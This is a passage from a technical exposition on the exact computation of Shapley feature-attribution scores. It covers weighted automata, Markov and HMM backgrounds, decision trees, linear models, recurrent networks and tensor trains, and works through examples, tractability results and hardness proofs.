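where Fⱼ belongs to the j-th of these positions. When the calculation reaches position i, it multiplies every row by Fᵢ − M and continues with the remaining positions. The score is then simply the average of the final n values. For the third symbol of aab these are 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2.

Either way, efficiency provides a cheap test of an implementation: the n scores must add up to f(w) minus the average output. (Chains of matrices are also easy to parallelise, because neighbouring matrices can be multiplied in pairs. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study exact scores with parallelism in mind.)

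### Global scores and the fourth tape

A position's global score is its average score over randomly drawn inputs. For strings, the inputs must all have a fixed length n, since otherwise position i might not exist. Because the input now varies, it can no longer be built into the machines' states, so Marzouk and colleagues give it its own tape.

The filling machine has four tapes: the pattern, the background string, the filled string and the input. It needs one state, because it can read the kept symbol from the input tape instead of tracking its position. The machine that also inserts the symbol at i has i + 1 states. The coalition automaton now reads a pattern and an input together and checks that they match. The paper's version has about n⁴ states. The earlier single automaton could replace it with at most n(n + 3)/2 states if it compared the two tapes directly.

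The first steps are the same as for a single input. Projecting out the model and then the background leaves an automaton that reads a pattern and an input and returns the change in value. The next step is to take the product of this automaton and the one for the coalition weights, because both automata read the same two tapes and the input tape is still needed. Another projection then averages over the inputs, and computing the total weight sums over the patterns.

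The extra tape multiplies the number of matrices by the size of the alphabet. A three-tape machine over the 20 amino acids has 21 × 20 × 20 = 8,400 matrices, and a four-tape machine has 168,000, though most of them are zero.

However, the definition makes every global interventional score zero, whatever the model, because Marzouk and colleagues draw the inputs and the fillers from the same distribution. Let V(S) be the average of v(S) over inputs. This is the average output on strings that take the positions in S from one random string and the rest from a second, independent one. Both strings have the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the average, and V(S) equals V of the complement of S.

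For a coalition S without i, let S′ contain every position outside S except i. Adding i to S′ changes V by V(S) − V(S ∪ {i}), the negative of the change from adding i to S. The two coalitions have the same Shapley weight, because m! (n − m − 1)! stays the same when m becomes n − m − 1, so the contributions cancel in pairs. In the running example, the third symbol scores 3/8 in strings that end in "ab", −3/8 for "aa", 1/8 for "bb" and −1/8 for "ba", and the average is zero.

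This part of the theorem is therefore correct but trivial, since an algorithm could return zero without using the model. Global conditional scores are also zero, because averaging a conditional expectation over its conditions gives the overall average for every coalition.

The construction is still useful because other global scores don't vanish. Global baseline scores add up to the average output minus f(r). With aaa as the reference and uniformly random inputs, the three positions score −1/8, 1/4 and 3/8 for the "ab" counter, which total 1/2. The inputs and the fillers can also come from two different HMMs, for example one fitted to favourable reviews and the other to all reviews. The scores then divide up the difference between the model's average outputs on the two distributions. The same algorithm works in this case because it projects the two distributions separately.

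In the matrix form, the second HMM becomes a third factor in the Kronecker products. If it has t′ states and matrices G(σ), a kept position contributes the sum over σ of A(σ) ⊗ H ⊗ G(σ), and a missing position contributes the sum over σ of A(σ) ⊗ H(σ) ⊗ G. Here H is the sum of the first HMM's matrices H(σ), and G is the sum of the second's. Computing one global score takes about n²(stt′)² multiplications and doesn't require tracking tapes.

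The average squared score is probably a better measure of how much a position matters overall than the average score, because squaring stops positive and negative scores from cancelling. It is also tractable. Summing out the pattern tape before the input tape leaves an automaton that reads an input of length n and returns the Shapley score of its i-th symbol. The product of this automaton with itself returns the squared score, and projecting the input distribution through that product gives its average. For the "ab" counter under the uniform background, the average squared scores at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 5/64, 1/32 and 5/64.

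However, the product squares the number of states. Averaging absolute scores is common practice, but this method can't do it because automata don't support taking absolute values or applying thresholds.

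## Computing conditional scores under a Markov chain

Unlike interventional scores, conditional scores require division. The conditional value of a pattern p is a quotient:

v(p) = [ Σ f(z) g(z), over all strings z in L(p) ] / P(p)

Here g(z) is the background probability of z. The divisor P(p) is the probability that the background produces a string matching p, so it depends on the pattern.

If the background is an HMM, projecting through the one-state matching transducer gives the numerator and denominator of v(p), so v(p) is easy to compute for any single pattern p. Summing these quotients over all 2ⁿ patterns is difficult, because such a sum is efficient to compute only when one small automaton computes its terms, and the quotient of two functions computed by automata generally can't be computed by an automaton.

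In 2024, Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that if the background is a Markov chain, the conditional scores of a weighted automaton can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the automaton, the size of the alphabet and the length of the string. Their main step is to build a small automaton that reads a pattern p and returns 1/P(p), which replaces division by P(p) with multiplication.

### Cutting the chain at each kept symbol

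A Markov chain draws its first symbol from a starting distribution and each later symbol from a distribution that depends only on the previous symbol. The transition probabilities may vary with position, so let Pₘ(τ | σ) be the probability of τ at position m + 1 given σ at position m.

Marzouk and de la Higuera use the pattern a#a#b as an example. Its probability is the product of three factors:

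- the probability of "a" at position 1
- the probability of "a" at position 3, given "a" at position 1
- the probability of "b" at position 5, given "a" at position 3

The last factor doesn't involve position 1 because, given the symbol at position 3, the later symbols in a Markov chain are independent of the earlier ones. P(p) therefore splits into one factor per kept symbol, and each factor depends only on that symbol, the previous kept symbol and their positions. The reciprocal splits the same way.

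A deterministic automaton can multiply these reciprocals together as it reads. Its states are triples (m, l, σ), where m is the number of symbols read so far, l is the last kept position and σ is the symbol there. We write G(τ, m | σ, l) for the probability of τ at position m given σ at position l. Before the first kept symbol, l is 0 and G is the probability of τ at position m. On a wildcard, the automaton moves from (m, l, σ) to (m + 1, l, σ) with weight 1. On a symbol τ, it moves to (m + 1, m + 1, τ) with weight 1/G(τ, m + 1 | σ, l).

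The values of G follow from a recursion over the symbols in between:

G(τ, l + 1 | σ, l) = Pₗ(τ | σ)

G(τ, m | σ, l) = Σ Pₘ₋₁(τ | ρ) G(ρ, m − 1 | σ, l), over all symbols ρ

The sum covers every symbol ρ that could come just before τ. For l = 0, the recursion starts from the initial distribution at position 1.

As an example, take a chain over {a, b} that starts with either symbol with probability 1/2 and then repeats the previous symbol with probability 0.9. On the pattern a#b, the reciprocal automaton takes these steps:

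| Symbol read | New state | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1, a) | 1/0.5 |
| # | (2, 1, a) | 1 |
| b | (3, 3, b) | 1/0.18 |

The chain can go from the "a" to the "b" through either an "a" or a "b", so the last divisor is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The weights multiply to 1/0.09, where 0.09 is the probability of the pattern.

The 2024 paper makes several slips in the recursion and its operation count, but the theorem still holds. The first line of the recursion has Pₗ₊₁ instead of Pₗ, which makes no difference if the chain uses the same probabilities at every position. The second line mixes up the symbols, so the printed formula gives 0.1 instead of 0.18 for a#b. The paper also states that computing one value takes mk operations for an alphabet of k symbols, but it takes about mk², because each step updates k probabilities with k terms each.

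### From reciprocals to scores

By Bayes' rule, the probability of z given that it matches p is g(z)/P(p) if z matches p and 0 otherwise. Marzouk and de la Higuera multiply an automaton for the chain, the matching transducer and the reciprocal automaton to get a transducer that computes this probability. Projecting the model f through this transducer gives an automaton whose value on a pattern p is v(p). Multiplying that automaton by the coalition automaton and taking the total weight gives the average of v(p) over all patterns with a given number of wildcards. To compute the averages after erasing position i, the machines treat position i as a wildcard whatever the pattern has there.

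The paper assumes that all probabilities are positive, which keeps every divisor above zero, but it is enough for the background to give the input w a positive probability. Every pattern p in the Shapley sum matches w, so P(p) is at least g(w). Divisions by zero then occur only on patterns that the coalition automaton gives weight zero, so the weights there can be set to anything.

The paper's version of the reciprocal automaton has (n + 1)²(k + 1) states, or 1,323 for 20 symbols over {a, b}. Combining all the machines literally for the "ab" counter produces more than two billion states, almost all of which a more direct calculation avoids.

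The direct calculation uses the same cuts. For two kept positions l < m with only wildcards between them, let B(l, m) be the average of A(zₗ₊₁) … A(zₘ₋₁) A(wₘ) over the possible fillers, given the input's symbols at l and m. The value of a coalition is then a product with one such matrix per gap. Let rₘ(c) be the sum of the automaton's rows just after position m, over all ways of keeping m and c − 1 earlier positions. It satisfies

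rₘ(c) = Σ rₗ(c − 1) B(l, m), over all l < m

starting from r₀(0) = α. A similar pass from the right gives columns. Joining rows and columns at position i gives, for each size, the sum of v over all coalitions that contain i, and subtracting this from the sum over all coalitions of that size gives the sum over those that don't. These sums determine every score. For the counter on a string of 20 symbols, all 20 scores take roughly 50,000 multiplications, including the work of computing the matrices B(l, m).

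### The string aab when symbols tend to repeat

Under the chain that repeats symbols with probability 0.9, the conditional and interventional values of most patterns of aab are far apart:

| Pattern | Probability | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ### | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a## | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| #a# | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ##b | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| aa# | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
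| a#b | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| #ab | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| aab | 0.045 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley formula turns these values into the following scores:

| | First a | Second a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.165 | 0.12 | 0.615 |
| Interventional | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.475 |

Both rows add up to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, as efficiency requires.

The pattern a## shows where the difference comes from. Interventional filling copies the last two symbols of a background string, which are "bb" 45% of the time. This gives abb, where the kept "a" and the first copied "b" form an "ab". Under conditional filling, the chain continues an "a" with "bb" only 9% of the time. The initial "a" makes further "a"s likely, and aaa contains no "ab". The expected count stays low until the "b" appears, so the "b" gets more of the credit.

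### When a kept symbol no longer cuts the chain

In an n-gram model, the next symbol depends on several previous symbols instead of one. Marzouk and de la Higuera say in their conclusion that the construction extends easily to such models if the number of symbols is small, but this looks harder than they suggest. If the next symbol depends on the previous two, a single kept symbol doesn't separate the string into independent parts. In the pattern a#a#a#a, no two neighbouring symbols are kept, so the string doesn't split into independent parts anywhere.

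For example, suppose that from position 3 onwards, each even position copies the symbol two places earlier, and each odd position copies the symbol just before it with probability 0.9. The first two symbols are random. If we know only that position 5 holds an "a", position 7 holds an "a" with probability 0.82. If we also know that position 3 holds an "a", the probability rises to 0.89. The last kept symbol and its position no longer determine the divisor, and neither does any fixed number of recent kept symbols, so giving the automaton a slightly longer memory isn't enough. This doesn't prove that the scores are intractable for such models.

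One workaround is to score blocks of symbols. If the next symbol depends on the previous d, then keeping a block of d neighbouring symbols makes the symbols before and after it independent given the block, and the original construction works with each block as a single symbol. The alphabet grows from k to kᵈ symbols, so blocks of three DNA letters need 64. The scores then apply to whole blocks and don't show how credit divides within them.

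HMMs have the same problem at every position, because an observed symbol is only evidence about the hidden state. Marzouk and colleagues point out that a naive Bayes model is an HMM that picks a hidden state at the start and never leaves it. With two possible hidden states, the odds between them after observing the kept symbols are

prior odds × Π [ Qⱼ(wⱼ | state 1) / Qⱼ(wⱼ | state 2) ], over all kept positions j

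where Qⱼ gives the probability of each symbol at position j. If these ratios differ from position to position, the 2ⁿ coalitions can lead to 2ⁿ different odds. No short list of states can keep track of them.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over a chosen subset of positions. This resembles subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some subset of a list of integers adds up to a given target. Van den Broeck and colleagues use subset sum to prove their hardness result for naive Bayes models. The result holds even for the function that returns the value of the variable linking all the features, when that variable is itself one of the features. For strings, this corresponds to an HMM whose first symbol gives its hidden state and whose later symbols are noisy signals of that state. The model to explain is a two-state automaton that checks only the first symbol. Van den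 Broeck and colleagues find the hardness surprising because conditional probabilities in naive Bayes models are easy to compute. The hardness comes from summing over coalitions, since each v(S) is easy to compute on its own.

Marzouk and colleagues list conditional scores for weighted automata as #P-hard under HMMs and NP-hard under empirical distributions, which draw a random string from a finite dataset. They derive both results from earlier ones for decision trees, which can be converted into automata. The exact labels need some caution, because the naive Bayes theorem of Van den Broeck and colleagues establishes only NP-hardness, while the 2024 paper describes the result for empirical distributions as #P-hard too. Either kind of hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

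The difficulty arises for a dataset because P(p) is the share of its strings that match p, so an automaton for 1/P(p) has to track which strings still match after each kept symbol. Ten strings have at most 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but a thousand have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

### The dispute over conditional scores

Researchers disagree about whether conditional scores are worth this trouble. Janzing and colleagues prefer interventional scores and object to attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately. In their view, software that treats features as independent computes the right quantity, but its output is presented as an approximation to the wrong one. TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for tree models, was also misdescribed. Marzouk and de la Higuera recount that its designers presented it as an exact method for the original conditional scores, and that later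 work showed it computes interventional ones.

The objection has not settled the matter. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the interventional one aside.

Sundararajan and Najmi add that conditional scores are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose the background is a dataset that contains the input, and no other string in it agrees with the input at any position. Keeping any single symbol then identifies the whole string, so v(S) = f(w) for every coalition except the empty one, and all positions get the same score regardless of how the model uses them. Long texts come close to this case because a few words are often enough to identify one document.

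A Markov chain avoids sparsity by smoothing the data, but it makes the strong assumption that once a word is known, the words before it don't affect the distribution of the words after it. The conditional scores are exact for the chain, but the chain is a crude model of language, so they can easily be further from the scores under the true distribution than estimates based on a better model.

On the other side, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats the dependence of interventional scores on improbable inputs, such as abb here, as a serious flaw. It also reports that some researchers don't object when conditional scores credit a feature that the function ignores, because they want to detect such indirect influence. Marzouk and colleagues also cite work by Christopher Frye and others that aims to align Shapley scores with the data manifold,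 roughly the set of inputs that occur.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead measures the effect of setting a feature to its value and letting the features that depend on it change. For a string that a Markov chain produces from left to right, setting a symbol changes the distribution of later symbols but not of earlier ones. The scores for aab are then 0.105, 0.06 and 0.735. Each filler depends only on the symbol before it in the completed string, so this version needs no division. The same polynomial method used for interventional scores makes it tractable for Markov chains and for n-gram models that look back a small, fixed number of symbols. But it removes only some of the artificial seams. The value of a## falls from 0.55 to 0.19, as under conditional filling, while that of ##b stays at 0.55 because the "b" has no effect on the symbols before it.

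*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) considers the usual axioms too restrictive and drops the requirement that interchangeable features be treated equally, so that causal knowledge can favour some orders of revealing features over others. For strings, the obvious order is left to right. If only that order is allowed, each symbol's score is the change in the expected output when that symbol is revealed. For aab, under conditional filling, the scores are 0.09, −0.09 and 0.9. The calculation uses only n + 1 coalitions, so the divisions cause no difficulty and the scores are tractable even when the background is an HMM.

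## Which other models reduce to automata and which do not

Most models explained with Shapley scores take a row of a table as input rather than a string. But if each of the n features has finitely many possible values, we can fix an order for the features and write the row as a string of n symbols. If an automaton computes the model's output from each such string, the model's scores become tractable too. Marzouk and de la Higuera, as well as Marzouk and colleagues, use this conversion to extend their theorems to decision trees, sums of trees and linear models.

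### Trees as sums of patterns

The conversion uses patterns again, this time to describe parts of the model instead of coalitions. A clause is a set of conditions on binary features that must all hold. With five features, the clause "feature 2 is 1, and features 3 and 4 are 0" is the pattern #100#. An automaton with n + 1 states can recognise a pattern over n features by moving forward one state per symbol and stopping at the first mismatch.

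A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of clauses, and it is true when at least one of them holds. It is disjoint if no input satisfies two clauses. Marzouk and de la Higuera give an example with four features, whose clauses are the patterns 1#11, 011# and #10#, where # matches either value. Any two of these patterns require different symbols at some position, so at most one clause holds for any input, and adding the three clause automata gives an automaton for the whole formula. If the clauses overlap, the sum counts some inputs more than once. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof by Marcelo Arenas and others that computing the scores of arbitrary DNFs is intractable even when the features are independent.

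Every decision tree is a disjoint DNF, because the path to each leaf is a clause and every input follows exactly one path. If the leaves predict numbers, we multiply each clause automaton by its leaf's prediction before adding them.

For example, suppose a tree with three binary features tests feature 3 first and predicts 2 if it is 0. Otherwise, it tests feature 1 and predicts 4 if that is 0 and 10 if it is 1. Its leaves are the patterns ##0, 0#1 and 1#1, which list the features in numerical order even though the tree tests feature 3 first.

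Let the input be 101, for which the tree predicts 10. The background is the Markov chain from the previous section, which repeats each symbol with probability 0.9, with 0 and 1 in place of "a" and "b". By linearity, we can compute the interventional scores for each leaf separately:

| Leaf | Prediction | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ##0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0#1 | 4 | −1.18 | 0 | 0.82 |
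| 1#1 | 10 | 2.95 | 0 | 2.95 |
| Whole tree | | 1.77 | 0 | 2.77 |

In the last leaf, a background string has a 1 in both tested positions with probability 0.41. Keeping either feature of the input raises this probability to 0.5, and keeping both raises it to 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.09 if it is kept first and 0.5 if it is kept second. The average, 0.295, times the leaf's prediction of 10 gives 2.95. The scores for the whole tree add up to 4.54, the difference between the prediction of 10 and the average prediction of 5.46. If the three features were independent and uniform, features 1 and 3 would score 2.25 and 3.25.

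Numerical features cause no difficulty for trees. A tree only tests whether a number is above or below certain thresholds, so the interval containing the number can serve as the symbol.

### Sums of trees and TreeSHAP

Many ensembles predict a weighted sum of their trees' outputs, including gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost and random forests that average numerical predictions. Adding the trees' automata gives an automaton for the ensemble. Marzouk and colleagues use this to prove that the ensemble's baseline and interventional scores are tractable whenever the background is an HMM.

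An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each has 64,000 leaves, and with 30 features, the literal construction produces clause automata with almost two million states in total. But linearity lets us score each leaf separately, and a leaf needs only one state if the matrices may vary with position. With a 10-state HMM, the quadrature method then computes all 30 scores for the whole ensemble in under nine billion multiplications.

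TreeSHAP computes interventional scores in polynomial time when the background is a dataset. Marzouk and colleagues extend this to backgrounds defined by an HMM. The practical gain is probably modest, because anyone with an HMM can draw a large sample from it and run TreeSHAP on the sample. The exact method avoids sampling error, which may matter for leaves that few strings reach. A leaf that requires ten particular values may match no record in a dataset of thousands, while an HMM fitted to the same records can still assign it a positive probability. How realistic that probability is depends on the HMM, and for tabular data the modeller must also choose an order for the features.

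Unlike TreeSHAP, the 2024 theorem gives exact conditional scores for trees and disjoint DNFs when the background is a Markov chain. The result extends by linearity to weighted sums of trees.

### Linear models and LinearSHAP

A linear model adds the weights wᵢ(σ) of the symbols σ at each position i. Marzouk and colleagues convert it into a chain of n + 1 states whose i-th transition has weight wᵢ(σ), but this is a mistake, because an automaton multiplies the weights along a path. In their example, the input 00 has weights 1 and −1, so the model outputs 1 + (−1) = 0, but the chain outputs 1 × (−1) = −1.

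The repair needs no additional states. The automaton has n waiting states and one final state. When it reads the symbol σ in the i-th waiting state, it can move to the next waiting state with weight 1 or jump to the final state with weight wᵢ(σ). After jumping, it stays in the final state with weight 1. Each path with a non-zero value jumps exactly once, so the sum over all paths is the sum of the jump weights. An intercept needs one more state.

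Marzouk and colleagues present the result for linear models as an extension of LinearSHAP, an algorithm that assumes independent features. For interventional scores, however, that assumption never mattered. Adding feature i to a coalition replaces the background's value at i by the input's value and leaves every other term of the sum alone. The score of feature i is therefore

φ(i) = wᵢ(xᵢ) − average of wᵢ(zᵢ)

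where xᵢ is the input's value and zᵢ the background's. This formula holds for any background distribution and depends only on how often each value occurs at position i. An HMM and an independent background with the same frequencies give identical scores. Dependence between features matters for conditional scores, and here the automaton is useful because it makes the scores of linear models tractable under a Markov chain.

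### Comparison with Boolean circuits

Before this work on automata, the broadest tractable class was the family of decomposable and deterministic Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit combines binary features through AND, OR and NOT gates. It is decomposable if the inputs of each AND gate depend on separate sets of features, and deterministic if at most one input of each OR gate can be true at a time. A disjoint DNF is a simple example.

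If the features are independent, the two properties make the average output easy to compute. The probability that an AND gate outputs 1 is the product of its inputs' probabilities, and for an OR gate it is their sum, so one pass through the circuit gives the average. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that scores are as easy to compute as averages for independent backgrounds, so the scores are tractable too. Marzouk and colleagues credit Arenas and others with proving tractability for this class and showing that tractability requires both properties.

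Neither class can efficiently represent every model in the other. Suppose a model with 40 binary features outputs 1 if the first 20 values match the last 20 in order. A small circuit can check this with 20 comparisons, each on a separate pair of features. An automaton that reads the features in their original order has to store the first 20 values. The corresponding part of the Hankel matrix has a 1 exactly where the two halves match, so its rank is 2²⁰, and the automaton needs at least 1,048,576 states. If we reorder the features so that the two in each pair are adjacent, three states are enough. Circuits avoid this problem because they don't have to process the features in a single order.

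Automata, on the other hand, can output any number, read strings of any length, and handle backgrounds whose positions depend on each other. Marzouk and de la Higuera suggest extending the results on Markov chains to decomposable deterministic circuits as future work.

### Recurrent networks and the closest string

To prove that computing scores is hard for a class of models, it is enough to show that the scores can be used to solve a hard problem. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, one such problem is the emptiness problem, which asks whether the classifier outputs 1 on any string of length n. With a uniform background, the classifier's average output is the share of these strings that it labels 1. As before, we can compute this average from f(w) and the scores of a single input w, and then check whether it is zero.

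Marzouk and colleagues prove that emptiness is NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU activations. Their proof uses the closest string problem, which is also NP-hard. The problem is to decide, given several strings of length n and a number k, whether some string differs from each of them in at most k positions. For 0011, 0101 and 1001 with k = 1, the answer is yes, because 0001 differs from each in one position.

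The network reads a candidate string and counts its mismatches with each given string. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so it needs a way to keep track of the position. Each given string therefore has its own row of n hidden units, and the count moves one unit along the row at each step. The l-th unit compares the current symbol with the l-th symbol of the given string and adds 1 if they differ. The last unit subtracts k, so that after n symbols it holds

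ReLU(d − k)

where d is the number of mismatches. This is 0 if the candidate is close enough and at least 1 if it isn't. The network adds up these values for all the given strings and outputs 1 if the total is at most 1/2, so it outputs 1 exactly on the solutions. An algorithm for its scores would therefore solve the closest string problem.

An automaton could also count the mismatches, since each count is a linear function of the candidate, but it couldn't apply the ReLU. Explaining the network's numerical score instead of its label doesn't help either, because another ReLU unit, applied to 1 minus the total, outputs 1 on solutions and 0 on everything else without a final threshold.

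### Votes and satisfiability

Even baseline scores, which involve no averaging over a background, are hard to compute for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote. Marzouk and colleagues prove this with 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause lists up to three conditions and holds if at least one of them does.

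For a formula with m clauses and n variables, the ensemble has n + 1 features, one for each variable and one extra. Each clause has a small tree that votes 1 if the clause holds and the extra feature is 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote 0. With 2m − 1 trees in total, a majority requires m votes, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if all clauses hold and the extra feature is 1.

Let the input be all ones and the reference string all zeros. Each coalition of variables is an assignment in which the kept variables are true and the rest are false. Adding the extra feature to a coalition changes the output from 0 to 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. All Shapley weights are positive, so the extra feature has a positive score exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

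A formula with the two clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" gives the following values:

| Kept variables | Clauses that hold | Majority label with the extra feature | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The extra feature scores 1/3. If we explain the number of votes instead of the label, it scores 4/3, the weighted average of the second column. That score is easy to compute for any formula, because each clause contributes to it separately. But we need the threshold to learn from the score whether all the clauses ever hold at once.

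### Weighted voting games

Thresholds can make Shapley scores hard to compute even in models without trees. In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A player is a dummy, with a Shapley score of 0, if joining a coalition never changes the result. With 2, 2 and 1 votes and a quota of 4, the third player is a dummy because a coalition wins only if it contains both of the others. If the quota is 3, any two players win together, so each has a Shapley score of 1/3. Deciding whether a player is a dummy is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

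Marzouk and colleagues build a ReLU recurrent network that keeps a running total of the votes and compares it with the quota at the end. When the input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, a feature's baseline score equals the corresponding player's Shapley score in the game, which is positive if and only if the player isn't a dummy.

A network with sigmoid activations can only approximate a jump from 0 to 1. Votes are whole numbers, so every losing total is at most q − 1 and every winning total is at least q, where q is the quota. A steep enough sigmoid therefore gives losing coalitions at most ε and winning ones at least 1 − ε. A dummy then scores at most ε, while any other player should score more. Marzouk and colleagues choose a slightly too large ε because their proof assumes that a decisive player changes the output by at least 1 − ε, when the guaranteed change is only 1 − 2ε.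 Any ε below 1/(C + 2) works, where 1/C is the smallest Shapley weight for N players. The required slope grows only with the logarithm of C, so the sigmoid doesn't have to be extremely steep. For 20 players, C is about 1.8 million, but multiplying the votes by about 29 is enough.

Hardness for baseline scores carries over to interventional ones, since a reference string is the same as a background dataset with a single member.

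### Thresholded automata

The hardness results for voting also apply to weighted automata with a threshold. Before the threshold is applied, a voting ensemble is a sum of trees and a voting game is a linear model, and both convert into automata in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for baseline scores on thresholded automata would therefore also solve 3-SAT and the dummy player problem. The problem is hard even for small automata, since the voting game needs only n + 1 states, or two if the matrices can vary with the position.

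Whether an ensemble's attribution scores are tractable therefore depends on how it combines its trees. Marzouk and colleagues contrast majority voting with soft voting, which averages the trees' numerical outputs. Attribution scores remain tractable for these averages, and for a boosted classifier's total output before a threshold or sigmoid turns it into a label or probability.

Two more recent papers find the same divide for other models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each feature. It proves that Shapley scores for these models can be computed in polynomial time in regression, if the features have finitely many values that can be listed, but are intractable in classification. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) considers rankings of a table's rows by their sums over selected columns. Comparing two rows means testing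 whether a sum exceeds a threshold. The paper uses this test to encode the counting knapsack problem, which asks how many subsets of a list of numbers have a sum within a given limit. That problem is #P-hard, and the paper proves that the columns' scores are equally hard to compute.

### Tractable and hard cases

In the table below, "hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP.

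| Model | Baseline | Interventional, HMM | Conditional, Markov chain | Conditional, HMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Decision tree or disjoint DNF | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Weighted sum of trees | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Linear model | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Automaton with a threshold | hard | hard | hard | hard |
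| Trees with a majority vote | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Sigmoid network | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| ReLU recurrent network | hard | hard | hard | hard |

Independent, Markov and dataset backgrounds are all special cases of HMMs, so the polynomial-time results for interventional scores apply to them too. For the last four models, interventional and conditional scores are hard to compute even when the features are independent.

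### The limits of worst-case hardness

These theorems rule out a fast algorithm that computes exact scores for every model in a class. They don't show that a particular trained network is hard to explain, because the networks in the proofs encode search problems, and training on ordinary data may never produce such networks.

They also don't rule out good approximations. Suppose a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and we estimate a baseline or interventional score by revealing the features in random order. A standard bound guarantees an error below 0.01 with 95% probability after about 74,000 random orders, regardless of the number of features. Each order requires only two model runs.

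This doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, because they depend on distinguishing zero from extremely small numbers. For example, if a formula with 20 variables has only one solution, and ten of the variables are true in it, the extra feature in the 3-SAT construction scores about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. Few users would care about a score that small, but an approximation with a guaranteed relative error would have to distinguish it from zero. Marzouk and colleagues leave the approximability of the hard cases to future work.

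Even exact scores remain tractable in some restricted cases. If the votes in a voting game add up to a modest number W, an automaton can use the running total as its state, and it needs at most W + 1 states if its matrices can vary with the position. The threshold affects only the end vector. The problem is therefore hard only when the vote counts are very large. The result on rankings similarly assumes that numbers are written in binary, where a few digits can represent a huge value.

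A tree ensemble can be written as a disjoint DNF, but the bound on the number of clauses grows exponentially with the number of trees. Each clause combines one leaf from each tree, which fixes every vote, so a majority vote over three trees with eight leaves each needs at most 512 clauses. With 100 such trees, the bound is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. For neural networks with binary weights and activations, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* by Marzouk and colleagues identifies width, rather than depth, as the main obstacle.

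## Tensor trains as a generalisation of weighted automata

Several calculations need fewer states when the matrices can vary with position. For example, a leaf of a decision tree needs one state instead of n + 1. A chain of matrices that can vary in this way is called a tensor train. It is the simplest member of a family of models that physicists introduced to describe quantum systems.

### From automata to tensor networks

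A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices, so a vector is a tensor with one index and a matrix is a tensor with two. A function on strings of length n over k symbols is a tensor with n indices, one per position, and kⁿ entries. For strings of 20 letters from the English alphabet, that is about 2 × 10²⁸ entries, far too many to store.

A tensor network represents a large tensor using many small ones. We can draw it as a graph with a small tensor at each node. An edge between two nodes is an index they share, and an edge attached to only one node is an index of the large tensor. To get an entry of the large tensor, we multiply entries of the small ones and sum over all values of the shared indices. This operation is called contraction, and it generalises matrix multiplication.

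In a tensor train the nodes form a chain. Each node has one index for the symbol at its position and shares one index with each neighbour. Choosing a symbol leaves a matrix, so the value of a string is

f(w) = A₁(w₁) A₂(w₂) … Aₙ(wₙ)

where A₁ has one row and Aₙ has one column. A weighted automaton on strings of length n is the special case with the same matrices A(σ) at every position, except that the first also absorbs the start vector and the last absorbs the end vector.

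The number of values that a shared index can take is its bond dimension, which corresponds to the number of states. The smallest possible bond dimension is again the rank of a table, but now each cut between two positions has its own table. For the "ab" counter on strings of length three, the table for the cut after the first symbol is:

| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
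| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This matrix has rank 2, and so does the matrix at the other cut. A train with bond dimension 2 can therefore count "ab" in strings of length three, although an automaton that works for all lengths needs three states. For strings of length four, the train needs bond dimension 3 at the middle cut.

A tensor train can treat positions differently without extra states, but unlike a weighted automaton, it works for strings of only one length. It must also learn about each symbol separately at every position, and it takes more memory. With 50 states and DNA strings of 100 letters, an automaton's matrices contain 10,000 numbers, while a train's contain almost a million.

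Tensor networks of other shapes can be much smaller than trains. A train that checks whether the first 20 of 40 binary features match the last 20 needs a bond dimension of 2²⁰ in the middle. A network that joins feature 1 to feature 21, feature 2 to feature 22 and so on needs only 20 edges of dimension 2. In general, the rank across a cut is at most the product of the bond dimensions of the edges the cut crosses (*TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026). Here the middle cut crosses all 20 edges, so the rank can reach 2²⁰.

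### Exact scores for tensor networks

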